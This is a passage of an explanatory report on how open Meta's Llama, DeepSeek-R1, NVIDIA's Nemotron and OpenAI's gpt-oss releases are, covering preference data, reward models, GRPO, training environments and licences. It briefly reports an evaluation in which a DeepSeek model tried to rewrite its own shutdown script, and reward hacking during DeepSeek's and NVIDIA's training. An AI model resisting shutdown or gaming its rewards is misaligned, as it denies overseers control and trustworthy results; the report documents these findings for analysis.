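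The money Meta spent on collecting preference data is a poor reason to withhold the data unless they still give the company an advantage. Touvron and colleagues argue that releasing the weights saves other companies the cost of pre-training, and releasing the preference data would likewise save them the cost of collecting their own. Meta had also benefited from over a million comparisons that other people had made public, but it released none of its own.

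Competition is therefore the stronger reason for withholding the preference data and reward models. A rival that had them could copy much of Meta's post-training without paying annotators. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from work after initial training, which makes this material more valuable than it was in 2023.

One good reply is that preference data go out of date. Lambert stresses that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so Meta's 2023 data would be of limited use to a competitor now. They would still be useful to someone studying how Llama 2 came to behave as it does. A company could publish its data after a year or two and lose very little.

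The other reply is that capable outsiders can manage without the data. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, a team of 10 to 15 people built Tülu 3 from Llama base weights and matched the performance of Meta's post-training. If so, withholding the data protected Meta less than the company might have hoped. The example also weakens the complaint that people need the original data to build a good chatbot, though it doesn't help those who want to audit Meta's.

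Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding Llama 2's preference data. Meta used no data from its users, though annotators' conversations could contain personal details or make individual workers identifiable. Privacy is a more serious concern for companies that collect preferences from the public, for example by showing ChatGPT users two answers and asking which is better. Removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous, but a developer could publish a sample checked for personal details or give approved researchers access to the full set.

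Contracts can also prevent a release. Lambert reports that data companies' standard terms often forbid customers to publish the data they buy. A company as large as Meta could presumably negotiate different terms, but only if it asked before the work began. Smith and colleagues describe similar disputes over training data in general, whose publication is complicated by privacy, licensing and consent, and regard them as unresolved.

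Safety is another argument for withholding the preference data and reward models. In 53% of Meta's safety comparisons, at least one of the two answers was unsafe, so publishing them all would release a lot of harmful text. Someone could also reverse a safety reward model's scores and train a chatbot to give the most dangerous answers. But anyone with the weights can already remove the chatbot's safeguards by fine-tuning, so the added risk may be modest. The safety argument also doesn't justify withholding the helpfulness data, which made up most of the preference data.

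Publishing the annotators' full instructions would avoid most of these difficulties. Meta published only a summary of its instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but later deleted the document, and Lambert had to recover a copy.

### The release inventory for Llama 2

| Sub-component | Mark | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Described only | Number of tokens, languages and some statistics, but no list of sources |
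| Supervised fine-tuning data | Described only | Number of examples, a few samples and a summary of the instructions |
| Meta's preference data | Described only | Number and average length of comparisons in each batch, and how Meta chose annotators |
| Meta's own evaluation prompts | Described only | Numbers, categories and samples |
| Pre-training code | Described only | The architecture and main settings |
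| Inference code, fine-tuning code and tokenizer | Released with conditions | Files under Meta's licence |
| Base and chatbot weights (7, 13 and 70 billion) | Released with conditions | Files under Meta's licence |
| Base and chatbot weights (34 billion) | Described only | Test results |
| Reward model weights | Described only | The loss, training settings and accuracy |
| Earlier versions of the chatbot | Described only | Charts comparing them with the final version |

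Meta held back the model with 34 billion weights because it had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour. The pre-training data barely count as described, since an outsider cannot use the description to check whether they include a particular website or book. Meta describes the reward models much better. A well-funded team could follow the same method, but it would need to collect its own preference comparisons, and the resulting model would reflect different people's preferences.

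Llama 2's weights and code are not marked simply as "released" because their licence attaches conditions. Fortune (2023) reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Meta also required people to share their contact details before downloading the files from Hugging Face, and prohibited them from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. This last condition made the missing preference data harder to replace. For instance, a developer could not have Llama 2-Chat judge a million pairs of answers and then train an unrelated chatbot on the results. Partly because of such conditions, people dispute whether Llama is open source. Mintlify's summary of the licence lists weights, code and documentation among the materials covered, but no datasets or reward models.

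### Meta's later releases

Meta did much the same with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025, publishing the weights under its own licences and withholding the human preference data. Another Interconnects article includes a guess, based on the Llama 2 figures and rumours, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for a final model alone.

Meta's licences changed more than the list of parts it released. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the 700 million threshold but dropped the ban on using outputs to improve other models. Developers could therefore use Llama to produce training data for their own models, though they still had no access to Meta's training data. The Llama 4 licence requires developers to display "Built with Llama" and to put "Llama" in the names of models derived from it. Lambert thinks these conditions have had little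 effect.

In 2026 Meta moved to a new model family, Muse, and at first withheld the weights of its main model, Muse Spark. In August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to release a new model's weights, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*. Three weeks later the company launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

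On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, presents this as a change of direction. Many developers can use the model for free, but companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold.

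Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, so researchers who study the downloaded model cannot assume that the version on Meta's servers behaves the same way. Meta's announcement does not mention the training data, preference data or reward models, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Meta withheld a reward model or never made one.

Meta still keeps its best model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons. As of late 2026, Meta decides model by model whether to publish weights, whereas it published them for every main Llama release from 2023 to 2025.

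## DeepSeek-R1: a reasoning model with no reward model for reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek trained the reasoning with verifiers instead of human comparisons like Meta's, so it needed tens of thousands of questions with known answers, and code to check the model's attempts.

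*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. Nature published a version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025, with a long supplement. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the company added details about the kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

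### R1-Zero: rewards from rules alone

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base weights of its previous model. The model has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them to process each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to these weights without any supervised fine-tuning. It skipped fine-tuning because Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

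For a maths question, code compared the model's final answer with a stored one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's program against test cases. A format reward, weighted equally with the reward for correctness, encouraged the model to put its working between a pair of markers, separate from the answer, but nothing scored the working itself. The Nature supplement lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were difficult to check.

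Guo and colleagues avoided a reward model for reasoning because long training runs against one tend to lead to reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have taken computing time.

On the 2024 AIME, a contest for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its working.

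Guo and colleagues' description of reasoning that emerged without human examples is true only of the post-training. The base model had already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from such answers, DeepSeek gave similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the same contest, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The method therefore seems to work without reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though this small model scored far below R1-Zero.

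### Group relative policy optimisation

A correct answer to a hard question should count for more than a correct answer to an easy one, and a bare reward of 1 does not distinguish them. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), deals with this by having the model answer each question several times. The code scores every answer and compares it with the rest of the group. If *r* is an answer's reward, its advantage, *A*, is:

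*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the other three less likely.

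If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be only +1 and −1. DeepSeek used groups of 16, in which the only correct answer would get an advantage of +3.87. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore depends on choosing questions that suit the model's ability.

For each answer, the training code tries to increase this quantity:

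min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps *ρ* within a range, so that a few lucky answers cannot change the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and *β*, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, controls the size of the penalty for that distance. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

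GRPO also removes the value model, a network of similar size to the main one that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. PPO, the method Meta used for Llama 2, normally requires a value model, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefits are therefore that it needs less computation and less tuning.

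### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and performed poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages and called the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

R1's training began with a few thousand "cold-start" examples. R1-Zero solved a set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these examples produced Dev1. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the motive was mainly to please users, and that reasoning written in the first person may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

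Dev2 came from another round of reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the working that were in the intended language. The added reward made the working easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek then applied rejection sampling to this model, keeping only its correct answers to a large set of questions, which gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing and translation, partly from V3's fine-tuning data. The exact total was 804,745, including 395,285 samples on maths and 211,129 on code. Rules could not check all of the reasoning samples, so DeepSeek-V3 judged some of them by comparing the answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek used these judgements only to select fine-tuning data.

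DeepSeek made Dev3 by going back to V3-Base and fine-tuning it on this dataset. Dev3 inherited none of Dev2's weights, so it could learn what Dev2 had learned only from the answers Dev2 had generated.

In the final stage, rules still scored maths, code and logic, but one reward model scored general answers for helpfulness and another scored them for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, after DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

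| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base, with rule-based rewards | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning of V3-Base on cold-start data | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1, with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning of V3-Base on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, with rules and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

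AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better. R1's score on it rose by over 25 points in the final stage, while its maths score hardly changed. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that AI judges prefer, since DeepSeek had V3 choose between answers using the prompt format of a similar test, Arena-Hard.

DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. When it trained for longer with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the score on programming problems fell. This is the reward hacking that DeepSeek had wanted to avoid in the reasoning training.

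### The release inventory for R1

| Sub-component | Mark | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Described only | Number of tokens, main languages and general types of source |
| Questions, answers and test cases for reinforcement learning | Described only | Numbers, subjects and formats |
| Cold-start data and the 804,745 fine-tuning samples | Described only | How DeepSeek made them, statistics and a few examples |
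| Preference pairs and safety labels | Described only | Numbers and the judging prompt |
| Data-processing code | Withheld | Little beyond the rule for removing test questions |
| Training code and verifiers | Described only | Formulas, settings and an outline of the system |
| Inference code | Released | Basic code for running the model |
| Base weights (V3-Base) | Released with conditions | Files published with V3 under DeepSeek's own licence |
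| R1-Zero and R1 weights | Released | Files under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use |
| Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 weights | Described only | Test scores |
| Helpfulness and safety reward models | Described only | Training method and settings |
| Reward model for reinforcement learning on reasoning | Never made | |
| Value model | Never made | |
| Distilled weights based on Qwen | Released | Four models |
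| Distilled weights based on Llama | Released with conditions | Two models, subject to Meta's licence |

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, a model whose reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards, so researchers could compare it with the finished R1. Meta had not given researchers a model like this. But replacing a reward model with a verifier did not make the training easier to inspect, because DeepSeek did not release the verifier's code, questions or test cases. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, calls the missing data-processing and training code the "secret sauce".

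### Distilled weights, and outputs as data

DeepSeek also used the roughly 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models, a technique called distillation. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and two on Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

Distilled models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contain none of R1's weights. Their architecture and pre-training come from Meta or Alibaba, and they were then trained to imitate R1's answers. Their names can make them look like smaller copies of R1, which is what rounding R1's weights to fewer bits would produce. An inventory therefore needs to list distilled weights separately, and information about the 8-billion-weight model's pre-training data has to come from Meta.

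Small models learned more from imitating R1 than from reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used to train R1 itself. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A distilled model of the same size, trained on R1's written reasoning (often called reasoning traces), scored 72.6%. For a small developer, then, R1's reasoning traces are more useful than its training method.

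DeepSeek withheld nearly all of its traces, but anyone who can run R1 can generate more. The MIT licence allows them to train other models on the results, which Llama 2's licence had prohibited. Generating traces is also cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its fine-tuning data at about $10,000, which covers computing but not annotators' wages, whereas Lambert estimated that Llama 2's human comparisons cost about $8 million.

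One model's outputs can also end up in another's training data unintentionally, as happened with the answers from OpenAI models in V3-Base's web data. An inventory of a model trained on traces should therefore name the model that generated them.

### Rebuilding the missing parts

Soon after R1's release, Hugging Face started *Open R1* (2025), a public project to recreate what DeepSeek had not released. The plan has three steps: reproduce the distilled models, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and take a base model through the whole multi-stage process.

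In May 2025 the team announced that the first step was complete. It had published Mixture-of-Thoughts, a dataset of 350,000 verified traces from R1 on maths, code and science, with instructions for training a 7-billion-weight model on it. In the team's tests, this model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. It was also slightly ahead on a science test and a programming test, but behind on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with 89.0% against 93.5%. The small leads are weak evidence of a real difference, particularly on AIME, which has only 30 problems, but the MATH-500 deficit is stronger evidence.

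Hugging Face published other datasets, including 220,000 maths traces and 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. It reports that a 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 using the programming solutions can outperform R1 on problems from an international olympiad.

The project also replaced part of the verifier. The programming site Codeforces does not publish its full test cases, so DeepSeek had used an earlier model to write test cases, which it kept private. Hugging Face generated and released a new set, with code that runs a model's programs against the tests and turns the results into rewards.

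Open-R1 has not announced that the other two steps are complete. Hugging Face has published a GRPO training script, but says in its plan that reproducing R1-Zero would probably require new large datasets of maths, reasoning and code questions. Computing cost is a smaller obstacle than it would be for pre-training, since DeepSeek reports a cost of about $202,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The work Open-R1 has finished reproduces the distilled models, not R1 itself, and depends on R1's weights because R1 generated the traces.

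Hugging Face also found that DeepSeek's original paper gave only a range, 4 to 64, for the number of answers per question averaged in its test scores, without specifying the number for each test. The team guessed 64 for AIME, 4 for MATH-500, 8 for the science test GPQA and 16 for the programming test LiveCodeBench. The supplement later listed them as 64, 16, 64 and 8, so only the AIME guess was right. The team's scores for the distilled models were still mostly close to DeepSeek's, though the largest model scored 63.0% on AIME instead of the reported 70.0%.

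The published figures for R1-Zero's training data also do not seem to match. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or 332,800 in all, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the supplement lists only 80,000 for reasoning, plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. The list may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the questions.

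Even so, DeepSeek disclosed more than most companies do. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve its algorithms (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

### Chinese releases up to December 2026

DeepSeek still publishes weights under the MIT licence, most recently for V4.1-Flash-1017 in October 2026 (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026). R1 came with basic inference code, but in October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own customers. Brand and Lambert think DeepInfer is probably far more efficient for DeepSeek's models than the free alternatives, and call this the first such release by a leading laboratory. On 2 December DeepSeek added its code for Huawei's chips. An analyst quoted in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (Cui,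 2026) notes that some parts of the full service, such as the software that balances work between copies of the model, are not yet public.

Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and a platform for checking the quality of training environments, but in it the company promises to release only the weights. It published them on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, went further and released some of its training environments, a step Brand and Lambert call rare for models of this size.

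Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the release, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the original K3. Removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase over K3. Outsiders cannot examine what Moonshot removed, and the company has also kept the uncut weights private.

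Alibaba has treated the large and small models in its new Qwen4 family differently. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, without releasing the weights, as Stan reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In early December it released the weights of a much smaller model designed to run on users' own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai is also holding back the weights of GLM-5.4 for now.

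DeepSeek may also withhold weights in future. Under a policy published on 3 December, it compares each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in areas such as cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. It can release the weights of a model that is weaker than the best open one. A model that is at least as capable needs further analysis and approval, and one at the global frontier needs documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

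Before DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it must test the model without the safeguards that run on its own servers. Those safeguards can make a large difference. In an outside evaluation described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them. The policy therefore requires separate approvals for the online service and the weights.

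## Nemotron: part of the data and the training environments released

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights but almost none of their training material. NVIDIA publishes much more with its Nemotron models, including trillions of tokens of pre-training text, most of the post-training data, the reward models and the simulated workplaces used in training. Nemotron is still not fully open, because NVIDIA keeps some datasets private and sets strict terms for the largest ones it shares.

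NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano (32 billion weights) in December 2025, Nemotron 3 Super (124 billion) in March 2026 and Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion) in June. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the same size as Nano, followed in August. Two more 3.5 models, Super VL and Bolt, came out in October, according to Briski's *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (2026). NVIDIA has announced Nemotron 4 for early 2027, according to Hintze's *KI-Agenten auf Speed*.

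### Twelve trillion tokens, with conditions

In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release over 10 trillion tokens of data, including everything it had the right to redistribute. The model card for Lightning (NVIDIA, 2026) lists published pre-training collections totalling about 12 trillion tokens. English web pages account for 9.1 trillion and program code from GitHub for 1.7 trillion. Most of the rest is synthetic text on specialised subjects and web pages about code and mathematics.

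Outsiders can't calculate what share of Lightning's training data is public. Lightning trained on more than 20 trillion tokens and the published files contain 12 trillion, but the true share could be higher or lower than the roughly 60% those figures imply. The 20 trillion includes repeats, since developers often train on their best texts more than once, and some of the published text may never have gone into Lightning.

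The published files also differ slightly from what the models trained on. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA noticed, after training had begun, that its quality filter was giving high scores to uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements. NVIDIA filtered the dataset again before publishing it, removing about 10.6% of the tokens. This made the dataset better for training new models but less accurate as a record of Nano's training.

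Some of the missing data are easy to identify. Nano and Ultra both trained on a category called Crawl++, which combines OpenWebText, BigScience and Reddit datasets, but NVIDIA's table of published collections doesn't include it. The Lightning card also lists 15 datasets as private. Six came from other organisations, including translations from TAUS and programming problems from HackerRank, and NVIDIA presumably has no right to pass them on. NVIDIA made the other nine itself, including puzzles called "Simple Sudoku" and "Simple Minesweeper", and the card gives no reason for withholding them.

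The conditions on the published data may matter more than these gaps. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet last updated in August 2026, describes the agreement that covers most of the pre-training collections, including all the web text. People must apply for access. They may not share the data and may use it only to train their own AI systems. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the user has 14 days to delete every copy and must certify the deletion.

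On a plain reading, these terms rule out much of what people want open training data for. For example, a researcher couldn't count slurs in the web text, and a novelist couldn't search it for her books, because neither is training an AI system. NVIDIA offers a sample without the access gate, which shows what the text is like but can't show whether a particular book is in the full collection. A developer who trains a model on the data may also be unable to repeat that work later, because NVIDIA can require it to delete the data.

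### Post-training data and reward models

NVIDIA is more open with its post-training data. It has published about 50 million samples, mostly under a Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse them for any purpose if they give credit. Other companies' models generated many of the answers. For example, in Nano's fine-tuning data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated solutions to maths problems and a version of DeepSeek-R1 generated solutions to programming problems. NVIDIA usually names the model that generated each dataset, though the Lightning card lists some as "Undisclosed".

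Knowing which model wrote the data is useful because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its biases as well as its skills. NVIDIA found that some of the models that wrote its data occasionally produced answers that promoted nationalistic narratives or sided with a political party. It removed these answers by searching for phrases such as "our values". A keyword search is bound to miss some cases, but most of the data are public, so other people can look for them.

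NVIDIA has also published the reward models for Nano, Super and Ultra. These are generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a score, whereas Meta's reward models for Llama 2 produced only a score. NVIDIA built Nano's reward model from a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, far larger than Nano. It reads a conversation and two possible answers, describes their strengths and weaknesses, rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then compares them on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

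NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, on pairs that already had ratings. The reward for each attempt was:

*R* = −10*F* − |*p*₁ − *g*₁| − |*p*₂ − *g*₂| − |*p*ᵣ − *g*ᵣ|

Here *p* is the reward model's prediction and *g* is the correct value, for the first answer's rating, the second answer's rating and the ranking. *F* is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction gets a reward of 0. Suppose the correct ratings are 4 and 2 and the correct ranking is 2, but the model predicts ratings of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3. The first rating and the ranking are each off by one, so the reward is −2.

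During its own training, Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and had the reward model compare each one only with the next, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The preference data came from NVIDIA's public HelpSteer3 dataset, part of a public dataset from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety examples. If Nemotron refuses a harmless request, researchers can therefore check whether the reward model or the human comparisons favour refusals, which they cannot do for Llama 2.

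### Environments

Much of the later training takes place in reinforcement learning environments. *NeMo Gym*, NVIDIA's introduction to its free library for building them, defines an environment as a system with four parts: a set of tasks, software that connects the model to its surroundings, a verifier that scores the result, and a "state" that records the current conditions during each attempt. NVIDIA says it has published 55 environments and about 2 million tasks.

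One of them, Workplace Assistant, simulates an office. It has five databases, 26 tools and 690 tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. If the task is to move a meeting with a colleague to Monday morning, the model first calls a tool to search the calendar. The tool searches the simulated database and returns the result as text. The model then calls another tool to change the meeting's time in the database. When the model has finished, the verifier compares the database with a stored copy of how it should look. The model gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

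Each attempt needs its own copy of the office. In Nano's training, each step used 128 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts. If they shared a calendar, a meeting deleted in one attempt would disappear from the others. According to NVIDIA's *resources server* documentation, every attempt has a session number, which the tools use to find the right copy.

Because the verifier checks only the final state of the databases, the model can complete a task in its own way. But a model that searched through a colleague's emails unnecessarily and then moved the meeting correctly would still get full marks. In another of Nano's environments, the model has to summarize documents in a set format and is rewarded only for the format, so an inaccurate summary can score as well as an accurate one. NVIDIA made this choice "for simplicity", and it may do little harm in a mixture of many environments.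 Outsiders would struggle to discover such a rule from the weights.

Environments don't fit neatly into the Columbia stack because a single environment can include data, code and model weights. The 690 office tasks resemble a dataset, but they can't be used without tools, which are code, and databases for the tools to act on. Some environments also contain another model. Nano's training used a Qwen model as the judge for questions about long documents, so anyone repeating that training also needs the Qwen model's weights. The release inventory should therefore list environments separately.

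A fixed dataset also can't replace an environment. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples exist before training starts, so another team can reuse them, but in an environment the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. A developer could publish a log of these attempts, but a different model would make different mistakes and need the environment to respond to them. If the environments stay private, other people can measure what the finished model does but can't repeat this training, find out what the model was rewarded for, or check whether the tasks resembled the tests the developer reports scores on.

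Outsiders can repeat much of Nemotron's reinforcement learning and could probably make a similar model, but they cannot reproduce some of the models exactly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* guide gives instructions for post-training that model with the company's free software. NVIDIA reports that Super made more than 1.2 million attempts in 21 environment configurations. For Nano, NVIDIA chose and ordered the tasks by how often a fine-tuned version of the model could already solve them, and that version is not among the checkpoints listed for release. Several of the datasets for Lightning's reinforcement learning, including one on web search, are also private.

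### Storing a weight in 4 bits

NVIDIA publishes most Nemotron models at several levels of precision. Lightning's 31.6 billion weights take up about 63 GB at 16 bits each and would take up about 16 GB at 4 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, which would be far too coarse if all the weights had to share them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale. The format stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and the computer multiplies this value by the block's scale. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is stored as 3 and becomes 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. A block of larger weights would have a larger scale.

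Each scale takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per weight and brings Lightning to about 18 GB. The actual file is larger because only the "expert" layers, of which the model uses a few for each token, are in 4-bit form. NVIDIA keeps the other layers at higher precision.

The compressed and full-precision versions are released separately because they suit different users. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* card recommends the 16-bit weights for further training and for making other compressed versions, and the 4-bit weights for running the model quickly. Anyone can compress the 16-bit weights to 4 bits, but this can't be reversed because different original values can end up as the same compressed value. In the example above, the 0.06 might have been 0.053 or 0.064.

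The two versions also behave slightly differently. On NVIDIA's tests, the 4-bit Lightning scored 81.6% on MMLU Pro, a knowledge test, and the 16-bit version scored 81.9%. The 4-bit version did worse on a test of long documents (49.2% against 52.0%) but slightly better on one of two tests of fixing software bugs. These differences are small and some may be chance, but a safety test of one version is still only indirect evidence about the other, so researchers should record which file they used.

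### gpt-oss: only the compressed, finished model

OpenAI, by contrast, released no training data with gpt-oss, two open-weight models which it published on 5 August 2025. It released only the post-trained weights, in a 4-bit format. NVIDIA therefore could not compare Nano's base model with the smaller gpt-oss model; *Nemotron 3 Nano* notes that "no base model was released with it". The gpt-oss licence is permissive, and Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) describes the models as open source.

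People can run gpt-oss cheaply, and they can fine-tune it, usually after expanding the weights to 16 bits, which makes the file larger but doesn't restore lost detail. They cannot compare the model before and after post-training, as they can with Llama 2. They also cannot build their own assistant from weights that OpenAI has not already trained to behave in a certain way.

Like DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss has still contributed a lot to public training data. On the Lightning model card, NVIDIA lists gpt-oss-120b as a source of dozens of its synthetic datasets.

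OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight model since gpt-oss, though the evidence is not conclusive. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* shows that the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to test its own chip in August 2026. The releases that OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include no open-weight model.

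### The release inventory for Nemotron 3 and 3.5

| Sub-component | Mark | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training collections | Released with conditions | About 12 trillion tokens, most of them only for training one's own models |
| Crawl++ pre-training data | Described only | The names of the sources |
| Datasets that NVIDIA lists as private | Withheld | Fifteen names and few details |
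| Post-training data | Released | About 50 million samples, most under a Creative Commons licence |
| Human preference data for Nano's reward model | Released | HelpSteer3 and part of an LMArena dataset |
| Reward models | Released | Separate files for Nano, Super and Ultra |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Released | 55 environments, with the software to run them |
| Training and evaluation code | Released | Recipes and libraries, mostly under the Apache 2.0 licence |
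| Base and post-trained weights | Released | 16-bit files |
| Compressed weights | Released | 8-bit or 4-bit files, depending on the model |
| Checkpoints from during pre-training | Withheld | None listed in the technical reports |

NVIDIA releases the weights of Ultra and the 3.5 models under OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, and those of Nano and Super under its own licence, which also permits commercial use.

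The missing checkpoints limit research. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA tested its new legal datasets by training a Nano checkpoint, which had already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens, on another 100 billion. The model's average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Other people can download the legal datasets, but they can't repeat the experiment exactly without that checkpoint.

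### Useful progress, or a label that claims too much

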